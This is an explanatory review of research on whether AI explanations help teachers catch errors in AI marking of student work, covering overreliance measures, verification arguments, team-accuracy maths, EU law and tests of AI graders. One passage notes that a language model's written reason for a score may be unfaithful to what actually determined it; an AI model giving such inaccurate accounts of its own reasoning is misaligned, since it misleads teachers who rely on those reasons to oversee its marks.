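# Whether explanations help teachers check AI assessments of student work

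## AI diagnoses of student work and what it means to over-rely on them

Some teachers now mark with the help of AI software that reads a student's answer and returns a score, usually with a sentence or two of reasons. The teacher then decides what to record. Suppose a mathematics class has to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 for 10 points. One student writes "3x − 4 = 2x + 5, so x = 9", but the solution is 17. The AI returns 5 out of 10, with the reason "The student expands the bracket incorrectly and so reaches the wrong solution." The teacher has thirty more answers to mark, and can keep the 5 or change it.

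Everything in that reason is true, but the score may still be wrong. Say the school's mark scheme gives 3 points for expanding the bracket, 4 for collecting the terms and 3 for the solution, with full credit for later steps that follow correctly from an earlier mistake. The student made one mistake, multiplying the x by 3 but not the 4, and did the rest correctly, so the answer earns 7, not 5. Researchers have begun to test whether reasons like this one help teachers notice the missing two points or just make the 5 easier to accept. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) put Greek teachers in nearly this position by showing them a score of 5 out of 10 for work that deserved either 8 or 2.

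Marking still seems to be a minor use of AI in schools, though the surveys disagree. YouGov polled 1,033 UK teachers in June 2026 for the education trade show Bett. Eight in ten used AI for their work, but only 8% of those users, or about 6% of all the teachers polled, marked or graded with it, according to Kenney's *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests*. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* gives a figure of 46% for marking among AI-using teachers in England in late 2025, but describes this use as "more limited in depth". The figures may differ because one poll counts teachers who have tried AI marking only once and the other does not. In the United States, 58% of public school teachers get no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback, according to an early 2026 Gallup survey reported in Malek Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance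 on AI Use*.

### Kinds of diagnosis

An AI diagnosis is any AI output about a student's work or knowledge, and the simplest kind is a score. A rubric judgement splits the score by criterion. For the answer above, it might give 0 of 3 for expansion, 4 of 4 for collecting terms and 1 of 3 for the solution. That makes checking easier, because the two missing points are now on one line. A misconception label names the error behind the answer ("multiplies only the first term in a bracket") and can be given without a mark. Both involve fine-grained judgement, which goes beyond right or wrong to decide how much credit a partly correct answer deserves or which of several misunderstandings produced it.

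A mastery profile draws on many answers at once and estimates, skill by skill, how likely the student is to have mastered each one. The estimates come from a cognitive diagnosis model, a statistical model that works backwards from a student's right and wrong answers to the skills behind them. It needs a table, known as a Q-matrix, of which questions require which skills. Here is an invented one with a student's results added:

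| Question | Expanding brackets | Collecting terms | Student's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expand 3(x − 4) | needed | | wrong |
| 2. Solve 3x = 2x + 5 | | needed | right |
| 3. Solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 | needed | needed | wrong |

With two skills there are four types of student: those who have both, those who have neither, those who can only expand brackets and those who can only collect terms. In DINA, one of the simplest of these models, a student who has every skill a question needs gets it right except for the occasional slip, and a student who lacks any of them gets it wrong except for a lucky guess. If the chance of a slip is 10% and the chance of a lucky guess is 20%, a student who can only collect terms would produce "wrong, right, wrong" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.576. The same calculation gives 0.128 for a student with neither skill, 0.016 for one who can only expand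 brackets and 0.009 for one with both, for a total of 0.729. If the four types are equally likely beforehand, the estimated probability that the student can collect terms is the share of this total from the two types with that skill, (0.576 + 0.009) / 0.729, or 80%. For expanding brackets it is 3%.

Another student who got only question 1 right would have the same total, one out of three, but the reverse profile. These models are attractive because they can distinguish between two such students. Their estimates can also change in ways a teacher might not expect. If the first student had also got question 1 right, the estimate for brackets would rise from 3% to 56%, but the estimate for collecting terms would fall from 80% to 56%, even though the answer to question 2 is the same as before. The second estimate falls because difficulty with brackets is now a less likely explanation for the wrong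 answer to question 3, which makes difficulty with collecting terms a more likely one.

Working systems are more elaborate. In *Beyond Scores*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a platform called XIA for pre-service teachers, who are students in teacher training. Its model is a neural network that also accounts for how hard each question is and how sharply it separates stronger students from weaker ones, a calculation no teacher could redo by hand.

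### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is whatever the system shows in support of its diagnosis. For the student who wrote "3x − 4", a teacher might see any of these:

| Kind of explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| Written reason | "The student multiplied the x by 3 but left the 4 unchanged, so the solution is wrong." |
| Highlighted passage | The student's working, with "3x − 4" in yellow |
| Contrastive (why this diagnosis and not that one) | "This looks like a misconception about brackets and not a slip in multiplication. A slip would probably give a number close to 12, and the student has kept the 4 from the question." |
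| Counterfactual (what would change the diagnosis) | "With 3x − 12 here and a correct solution from there, the score would be 10." |
| Confidence score | "70% confident in this score" |

Unlike the others on this list, a confidence score gives the teacher no reason for the diagnosis, only an estimate of how likely it is to be right. Systems can also combine displays. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, had GPT-4 judge whether tutors' praise of students was effective, and also had it produce a written reason and a highlighted copy of the tutor's words. They showed people the verdict alone, with either explanation, or with both.

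The terms "contrastive" and "counterfactual" have no settled meanings. In XIA, a contrastive explanation shows how the estimate changes when the answers change. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a student who gets question 1 right and questions 2 and 3 wrong has an estimated mastery of 40%. If the student had got only question 2 right, the estimate would be 34%, so question 1 carries more weight. Many people would call that a counterfactual. XIA's own counterfactual works in reverse, from mastery to answers. A teacher who thinks a student's mastery is closer to 34% than to the estimated 52% can enter 34% and see that such a student would probably have got all three questions wrong. The teacher can then compare that with the student's actual answers.

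In *Explainable AI in education*, a report for the European Commission, Bellas, Ooge and colleagues (2025) contrast programs that follow written rules with programs that learn numerical parameters from data. A rule-based program can easily explain its output by displaying the rule it applied, but a large language model has no such rule and generates its written reason the same way it generates the score. That reason may or may not be faithful, meaning that it states what actually determined the score, and a teacher cannot tell which by reading it.

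### Overreliance and underreliance

Suppose a student's work deserves a 7 but the AI gives it a 5. If the teacher records the 5, that is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI diagnosis. If the AI had given a 7 and the teacher had lowered it to 5, that would be underreliance, which means rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct diagnoses and rejecting wrong ones.

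| | AI diagnosis is right | AI diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **Teacher rejects it** | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Researchers use different terms for these errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, call overreliance "detrimental adherence" and underreliance "detrimental overriding". Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, count reliance as appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By this definition, a teacher who accepts a correct score without reading the student's answer is not relying on the AI appropriately, even though the outcome is right.

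Real marking fits the table only roughly. A teacher who records the AI's 5 might have given a 5 anyway, in which case the AI did no harm. To find out, researchers have to ask for the teacher's judgement before showing the AI's diagnosis. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this stricter test, counting overreliance only when someone starts out right, sees wrong advice and switches. A teacher can also choose a score between their own and the AI's. The usual measure of this is the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) discusses. It is the distance a person moves towards the AI's number, as a share of the distance between that number and their own first one. A teacher who first thinks 7, sees 5 and records 6 has moved half the way, for a weight of 0.5. The weight is the same whether the 5 was right or wrong, so it cannot identify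 overreliance without a correct mark to compare with.

That correct mark is easier to establish in some studies than in others. Goulas and colleagues labelled each of five parts of the student's answer as correct or incorrect, so anyone could count up the fair score. Chen and colleagues had two experienced tutors label the praise and a learning scientist settle their disagreements. Mastery is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe it directly. Wei and colleagues estimated each student's "true" mastery from a longer record, about 25 questions per skill, using the same type of model that runs inside XIA. They checked that the estimates broadly tracked the share of questions students got right. Even so, a teacher who is "wrong" by that standard has disagreed with a version of the model that had more data, which seems to me weaker evidence of an error than a miscounted score.

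### Why the acceptance rate is not enough

Software logs make it easy to count how often teachers accept an AI's diagnoses, but the count alone doesn't show whether they rely on the AI well. If an AI diagnoses 80 out of 100 answers correctly, two teachers could each accept 80 of its diagnoses and get very different results. The first accepts exactly the 80 that are right and corrects the other 20, so all 100 final diagnoses are right. The second accepts at random, which means accepting about 64 right diagnoses and 16 wrong ones, and rejecting about 16 right ones and 4 wrong ones. Even if this teacher corrects all 4 of the wrong diagnoses they reject, at most about 68 of the final diagnoses are right.

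Accuracy can mislead too. A teacher who accepts all 100 diagnoses without looking gets 80 marks right, more than the teacher who accepts at random, but catches no errors. Mishra and colleagues found something similar in an experiment outside education, in which 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations made people's decisions more accurate by getting them to follow the advice more often, but people became no better at telling good advice from bad. When an AI is mostly right, following it more often is enough to raise accuracy. A study of marking therefore has to report separately how teachers responded to right and wrong diagnoses.

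### Trust, assisted accuracy and unaided judgement

Studies in this area measure three outcomes that are easily confused. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Raees and Papangelis separate it from reliance, which is behaviour, because people may distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust one mainly because it tends to agree with them. A teacher who reports more trust after reading an AI's reasons does not necessarily catch more of its errors.

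Assisted accuracy is how accurate a teacher's marks are when the teacher has the AI's help. Goulas and colleagues, for example, measure the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair mark, so recording 5 for work worth 8 is a gap of three points. A teacher can have good assisted accuracy without contributing anything. The teacher who accepts all 100 diagnoses does exactly as well as the AI would alone, so this is not complementarity, which requires teacher and AI together to do better than either does alone.

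Unaided judgement is how well a teacher marks without seeing an AI diagnosis, so researchers can only measure it by taking the AI away. Chen and colleagues included such a condition as a baseline, but they would need to repeat the test over time to learn whether months of AI-assisted marking improve or weaken a teacher's judgement. A good explanation might teach a new teacher to spot a misconception, while a teacher who only confirms scores might get out of practice.

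Much of the wider research on reliance also involves people with no special knowledge of the task. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices and two tested people with experience of the subject or of AI. Teachers know the mark scheme and often know the student, so results from novices may not apply to them.

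## Why an explanation might help a teacher catch an error, and why it might not

If an AI gives 5 points to the answer "3x − 4 = 2x + 5, so x = 9", any mathematics teacher who compares the answer with the mark scheme will see that it earns 7. But the teacher may not make the comparison, because there are thirty more answers to check and most of the AI's scores are right. An explanation can help the teacher compare them more quickly, but it can also make the comparison seem unnecessary.

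### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a correct answer, not always consciously, and accept the AI's output when checking doesn't seem worth the trouble. In a simple version of this account, a teacher checks when

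chance that the AI is wrong × harm of accepting a wrong diagnosis > cost of checking

We can measure both the harm of a wrong score and the effort of checking it in minutes of a teacher's time. Suppose a teacher would spend one minute to save a student from a one-point error on homework, and that one AI score in five is wrong, usually by two points. Accepting a score without checking it then does expected harm worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 minutes, or 24 seconds. If marking the answer afresh takes 60 seconds, the teacher will accept the score.

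Suppose the AI shows how many points it gave each line of the student's working, which cuts the time for a check to 15 seconds and makes checking worthwhile. The display may also look so convincing that the teacher comes to think only one score in twenty is wrong. The teacher's estimate of the expected harm then drops to 6 seconds, so even a 15-second check no longer seems worthwhile.

| What the teacher sees | Chance of error, in the teacher's view | Expected harm | Cost of checking | Does the teacher check? |
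|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 20% | 24 seconds | 60 seconds | No |
| Score and points per line | 20% | 24 seconds | 15 seconds | Yes |
| The same, but the teacher finds it reassuring | 5% | 6 seconds | 15 seconds | No |

An explanation that reassures the teacher without making checking faster can leave students worse off than no explanation. On an important exam, the same teacher would spend five minutes to prevent a one-point error. If the AI gives only a score, the expected harm from not checking is 0.2 × 2 × 5 = 2 minutes, so the teacher marks every answer afresh. If a fluent explanation lowers the teacher's estimate of the error rate to 5%, the expected harm falls to 30 seconds and the teacher stops checking, even though the AI is still wrong one time in five.

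An explanation that reassures the teacher does no harm if the AI is accurate enough to justify it. If the AI really were wrong only 5% of the time, knowing that would save the teacher time. An explanation would help more if it looked convincing beside a correct score and odd beside a wrong one, because the teacher could then see which answers need attention.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. In their first experiment, 340 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half saw only the AI's choice of exit. The others also saw its route drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. On small and medium mazes (10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares), people accepted wrong exits about as often with the route as without it. On large ones (50 by 50), they accepted wrong exits less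 often with the route. The researchers had expected the route to help on medium mazes too, but it helped only where solving the maze unaided was very laborious. In later experiments, people accepted the AI's wrong answers less often when the explanation was easier to follow, and when a correct answer earned them more money.

By this account, explanations often fail in other experiments because checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task. That may well be true of short mathematics answers, which a teacher can mark in seconds. Explanations could save more time on long answers, but the researchers built their maze explanations so that every wrong one contained a visible mistake. An AI's reason for a wrong score need not contain one, and its reason for the 5 did not.

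Other researchers attribute overreliance more to mental habits than to weighing effort against reward. One such habit is anchoring, where a teacher who sees the AI's score of 5 first may start from 5 and adjust too little. If such habits are the main cause, making checking easier will not be enough, and teachers may need prompts that make them think before they see the AI's answer. The maze results do not rule this out, but they show that overreliance changes with effort and reward, which would be hard to explain if it were purely a habit.

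### Explanations that allow verification

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a stronger claim, that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people check whether the AI's output is correct. A route through a maze does this, because it may take minutes to find but only seconds to follow with a finger. Most explanations in the research literature instead show which features of a case influenced the AI, and someone can know exactly what influenced a prediction without knowing whether it is right.

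To support the claim, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification, and 21 of those showed no such gain. The other three did, but people did just as well when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were known. An explanation may have looked more verifiable to them because it had helped people.

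Their argument also implies that faithfulness matters less than it might seem. An explanation is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect how the AI reached the score, but it can still point the teacher to the line of working that shows whether the score is right. For a single decision, they argue, the teacher only needs to be able to check the answer. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to predict how the AI will behave on next week's homework.

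A sum of rubric points is almost as easy to check as the maze. Suppose the AI supports its 5 with "expansion 0 of 3, collecting terms 4 of 4, solution 1 of 3". The teacher can confirm at a glance that 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, but this would only catch an addition error. To find the actual error, the teacher has to compare each number with the student's working and remember the mark scheme's rule about steps that follow from an earlier mistake, which makes the solution line worth 3 of 3. The breakdown makes this quicker for a teacher who knows the rule, because it replaces one vague question with three narrow ones, but a pre-service teacher who had never heard of the rule could look at the same numbers and find nothing wrong.

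The quality of an argument in an essay is much harder to verify. Suppose the AI gives an essay 4 out of 6 for argument because "the claim is clear, but the student does not answer any objections". The second part of this reason is factual, and the teacher can reject it if a paragraph does answer an objection. But a teacher who suspects the AI has missed something has to look through the whole essay, because no single passage can show that something is absent. If the AI had said that the student does answer an objection, the teacher would only need to check the relevant paragraph.

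The rest of the diagnosis is even harder to check. The AI's reason doesn't show why an essay with a clear claim but no reply to objections deserves a 4 rather than a 3 or a 5. Highlighting the best sentences would not help much either. Fok and Weld describe an AI that highlights several phrases of praise in a film review and concludes that the reviewer liked the film. The review does contain that praise, but it goes on to call the film terrible. An essay can likewise contain three good sentences and no coherent argument, and the teacher can only find that out by reading it. If reading it takes six minutes, the explanation has saved the teacher almost no time, and it may have made the 4 look well founded.

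Fok and Weld connect this with older research on how groups solve problems. Psychologists distinguish tasks with an answer that one member can demonstrate to the others from tasks that call for judgement, and most tasks fall somewhere in between. To demonstrate an answer, people need a shared system of rules, enough information, and enough knowledge to recognise a correct solution. A mark scheme supplies the rules for the equation. Schools can partly do the same for essays by agreeing on sample essays for each score, so that the teacher can judge whether this one is closer to the sample 4 or the sample 5. Experienced markers may still disagree, and then it isn't clear that accepting the AI's 4 was an error.

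Misconceptions pose a further problem, because the teacher has to choose between several possible causes. In another of the paper's maze examples, the question is which of three exits is *nearest*. A route to one exit proves little, and a person needs to see the shortest route to each. Similarly, a note that "3x − 4" fits a misconception about brackets doesn't show that this is the best diagnosis, because the student may instead have been careless. A contrastive explanation that sets out the evidence for both causes would let the teacher compare them. Fok and Weld offer the maze version of this argument as a conjecture and did not test it.

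### When a reviewer improves on the AI

A teacher reviewing an AI's diagnoses needs to correct the wrong ones and keep the right ones. A teacher who looks hard for mistakes will also change some diagnoses that were right, and this can cancel out the benefit of the errors caught.

Take a diagnosis that can only be right or wrong, such as whether a student's answer shows a particular misconception. The AI is right with probability *p*. The teacher accepts a share *a* of the right diagnoses and a share *b* of the wrong ones. Because there are only two possibilities, rejecting a wrong diagnosis corrects it and rejecting a right one spoils it. The final diagnosis is right if the AI was right and the teacher accepted it, or if the AI was wrong and the teacher rejected it:

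team accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

The AI alone has accuracy *p*. Subtracting this from the team's accuracy leaves (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) − *p*(1 − *a*), so the team beats the AI only if

(1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) > *p*(1 − *a*)

The left side represents the AI errors the teacher corrects, and the right side represents the correct AI diagnoses the teacher changes to wrong ones. For complementarity, the team must also outperform the teacher working alone.

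If the AI is right 80% of the time, it produces four right diagnoses for every wrong one. The teacher's rejection rate for wrong diagnoses therefore has to be more than four times the rejection rate for right ones. At 95% accuracy there are nineteen right diagnoses for every wrong one, and the ratio has to exceed nineteen. Here is what happens with 400 diagnoses and a teacher who rejects half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones:

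| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI's right diagnoses | 320 | 380 |
| AI's wrong diagnoses | 80 | 20 |
| Errors the teacher corrects | 40 | 10 |
| Right diagnoses the teacher spoils | 16 | 19 |
| Right diagnoses after review | 344 (86%) | 371 (about 93%) |

The same teacher, with the same skill, raises the weaker AI's accuracy by six percentage points but lowers the better AI's by about two. Students still get more correct diagnoses with the better AI, but they would get even more if nobody reviewed its diagnoses. A teacher who catches half of an AI's errors can reject up to 12.5% of the weaker AI's correct diagnoses without lowering its accuracy, but only about 2.6% of the better AI's. Even a perfect reviewer could add only five points to the better AI's accuracy, which is already 95%.

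A reviewer who can't tell right diagnoses from wrong ones accepts both at the same rate, so *a* equals *b*. The condition then reduces to *p* < 0.5, which means such a reviewer lowers the accuracy of any AI that is right more than half the time, unless the reviewer accepts everything. An explanation that persuades teachers to accept more diagnoses, both right and wrong, can therefore raise accuracy because they overrule the AI less often. To make review worthwhile, an explanation must lower *b* without lowering *a* much.

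Teachers are also unlikely to behave the same way with both AIs. In the homework example, if the real error rate falls from 20% to 5%, the expected harm falls to 6 seconds, so a well-informed teacher would reasonably skip even the 15-second check. As the AI improves, review becomes harder to do usefully, and teachers have less reason to do it. A few serious errors could get through as a result, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the marks are for.

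When work is scored out of ten, a teacher who rejects a wrong score may still not give the right one. Fok and Weld illustrate this with two people who sort images into 1,000 categories, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can tell perfectly when it is right, and both do the task themselves when it is wrong. One is 80% accurate alone and ends up with 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. The other is 50% accurate alone and ends up with 55%. Both catch all the AI's errors, but the first person corrects more of them. A teacher can also correct a mark only partly. For example, changing a 5 to a 6 when the answer deserves a 7 halves the error.

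The formula does not determine what happens when the teacher knows something about the student that the AI doesn't. A teacher may know that one student copied the working from the board, or that another expanded brackets correctly all week and was rushing to catch a bus. Suppose the AI is right on 380 of 400 answers, but the teacher knows something like this about ten of the 400, and the AI is wrong on eight of those ten. If the teacher overrules it on those ten and accepts everything else, eight diagnoses improve and two get worse. The total rises to 386, or 96.5%, even though the AI looked nearly impossible to improve on. The formula still gives the right total, but the AI's overall accuracy of 95% was a poor guide to whether this teacher could help, because that depended on the teacher knowing which ten answers to look at.

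A teacher's knowledge of a student beyond the written answer makes the teacher's judgment harder to evaluate. Suppose the teacher knows that a mistake came from haste and rejects the AI's diagnosis of a misconception. If researchers decided the correct diagnosis from the written answer alone, they may count the teacher as wrong. An explanation can at least show the teacher what evidence the AI had. A note such as "Based on this answer only" would tell a teacher who has watched the student work all week that they have relevant information the AI lacked.

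### Evidence from other fields

Most of the experimental evidence on whether people and AI do better together comes from outside education. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54), but better than the person alone when the person was stronger (g = 0.46).

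In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy, an AI managed 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI again scored 73%, and together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If they are right, expert teachers could add more than the novices who took part in most of these experiments, at least on work they mark better than the AI does. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to the results.

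That analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. The same team has since updated it for generative AI, the kind that writes text, in a review carried out largely by AI agents. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report 1,955 results from 420 papers. Overall, people working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself.

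But the update differs from the original on explanations. Gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI explained itself. People may have used the advice more wisely, but they could have made the same gain by simply following a better AI more often. Comparing the person and AI together with whichever does better alone would distinguish these two possibilities, and Vaccaro and colleagues report no matching link between explanations and gains on that comparison. They call the analysis exploratory because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in many other ways.

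The closest parallel to a teacher who knows things the AI doesn't comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI saw only the X-ray, so the history is something like a teacher's knowledge of the student. The researchers judged each reading against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

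The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and they changed their estimates in response to its predictions, but on average they became no more accurate. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Clinical history cut the average error in the radiologists' estimates by about 4%, so they had useful information of their own but did not combine it well with the AI's predictions.

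Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. To see why independence matters, suppose a teacher thinks there is an even chance that a student has a misconception about brackets. The student's wrong answer raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. An AI assesses the same answer and also gives 75%. A teacher who treats this as independent evidence will triple the odds again, to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the AI's estimate is based only on what the teacher has already considered, the probability should stay at 75%.

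In the researchers' model, someone whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight still benefits from seeing its predictions, though less than they could, but someone who ignores the overlap can end up worse off than with no AI. Based on how the radiologists behaved, the researchers calculate that most cases are best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

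The radiologists in this experiment saw AI predictions without explanations, and the researchers caution that generative AI may be different. But the results suggest another use for explanations. If an AI shows which line of the student's working it relied on, the teacher can see whether it has found something new or is repeating what the teacher already knows. The experiment didn't test whether this kind of explanation would be enough.

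### What EU law requires

European law relies heavily on explanation and human review to protect people from AI errors. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, along with those that decide on admissions or watch for cheating in exams. It makes exceptions for systems that play a minor part, and its preamble gives the example of a tool that flags marks a teacher has already given if they depart from the teacher's usual pattern.

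For high-risk systems, Article 13 requires developers to make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to override it and staying aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a school, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

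These duties fit the first half of the verification argument better than the second. A teacher who can interpret a score and has the authority to change it may still be unable to tell, in the time available, whether it is right. The articles set no minimum share of errors that the teacher must catch, and they do not address whether the reviewed marks are more accurate than the AI's own.

Most of the duties do not apply yet. The original date for high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, moved it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as educational assessment. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary. The European Union says it postponed the date because technical standards and national authorities were not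 in place on time.

If a developer puts a marking system on the market before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the high-risk rules will not apply to it, and schools can keep buying the same model after that date. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include many state schools, must still comply by 2 August 2030. The EU did not postpone Article 86, so it seems to apply from August 2026, the Act's general start date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those start in December 2027, so students probably can't rely on it before then.

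Schools and other organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support that understanding. This duty is the closest thing in the Act to a right to training for teachers who review AI marks.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where the law allows such decisions, people must generally be able to ask for a human to intervene and contest the result, and they are entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. A final exam grade could well count as significant, but a homework mark probably would not.

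Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, so it does not apply if a teacher reviews each score. But European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a token review is not enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A school whose teachers confirm nearly every AI score unchanged could face the same argument.

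## Tests of AI graders: which errors they make and whether their stated reasons are real

Reviewing an AI's marks is most useful where the AI is often wrong and the teacher knows better. In several tests from 2026, AI graders did well on answers that were plainly right or plainly wrong, and under mark schemes that spelled out every step. They did worse on partly correct work, and where the mark depended on how serious a mistake was or on unwritten rules.

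### Partly correct answers

In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) had AI models mark 304 biology answers. Each of 152 high school students wrote two answers in Hebrew, one explaining why carbon monoxide from smoking makes exercise harder and the other why anaemia does. An expert in biology education marked every answer on ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it mentioned a change in energy production. The researchers compared this expert's marks with those of several other markers, including a second human expert, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and a much smaller language model. They had trained the small model on earlier answers from 669 students, whereas the large models saw only ten marked examples per criterion.

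The table gives the average number of criteria, out of ten, on which each marker disagreed with the first expert about the smoking question.

| Criteria met, according to the first expert | Second expert | Small trained model | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.32 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.27 | 2.25 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 2.96 | 1.61 |
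| 8 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

GPT-5.2 disagreed with the first expert on about three of the ten criteria when an answer met six of them, and on almost none when it met all ten. The second expert largely agreed with the first however many criteria an answer met, which suggests the criteria were clear enough for a specialist to apply even to partly correct answers.

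Disagreement on three criteria does not always mean a three-point error, because credit wrongly given on one can cancel credit wrongly refused on another. The total may look right, but a teacher who used the criteria to plan the next lesson could reteach what the student already knew.

GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern on the anaemia question. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of the large models on smoking but by far the worst on anaemia, where it marked an average of 5.6 criteria as met in answers that met none. GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-4o, an older model, but the prompts came from earlier work with GPT-4o, and this may have limited the newer models' performance.

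Gurin Schleifer and colleagues suggest letting the AI mark the clearly right and clearly wrong answers and sending the rest to a teacher. A school that tried this would have to sort answers by the AI's score, because no expert would have scored them yet. If the AI gave full marks to a partly correct answer, no teacher would see it. The study groups answers by the expert's score, so its figures don't show how often this would happen.

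### Later steps and the seriousness of mistakes

For the student who wrote "3x − 4", the AI's reason correctly named the mistake, but its score took off too many marks for the work that followed. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes a similar problem in a US university computer science course on proofs. The study used 30 students' answers to one hard question, whose five parts built on one another. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and an AI grader based on OpenAI's o3-mini each marked every answer by choosing a level from the rubric.

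On the first part, all three graders nearly always chose the same level for the quality of the solution. On the last part, the two assistants agreed on 93% of answers, but the AI agreed with each of them on only 33%. The AI often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than the assistants did. It also took marks off when students skipped steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes when they approached the proof differently from the instructor. Someone who has taught the course knows how to handle these cases, but the AI had only the rubric and the instructor's solution.

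Agreement did not fall steadily from part to part. On the third and fourth parts, the two assistants agreed with each other on only 73% and 70% of answers, and the AI agreed with the graduate assistant almost as often. With only one question, we can't tell whether the AI struggled with the last part because it came last or because it was difficult in some other way. o3-mini dates from early 2025, and newer models may handle long proofs better.

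### Harsh marks

Newer and more capable models can still grade very harshly. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven models mark 56 projects by third-year university statistics students and compared their marks with those of teaching assistants. The assignment was to find a dataset, analyse it and write a paper about it.

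| Model | Average difference from the assistants' marks, in points out of 100 | Correlation with the assistants' marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | −48.1 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | −40.9 | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash (Z.AI) | −26.9 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | −21.3 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | −6.3 | 0.46 |

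GPT-6 Sol's marks were 48 points too low on average, but adding 48 to each would still leave many projects with marks quite different from the assistants', because its correlation with them was only 0.61. Haiku 4.5 came closest to the assistants on average, partly because its errors went in both directions and cancelled out. Ignoring direction, its errors averaged 14 points, about the same as Gemini 3.8 Flash's, and it had the lowest correlation of the seven. It also marked only 50 of the 56 projects.

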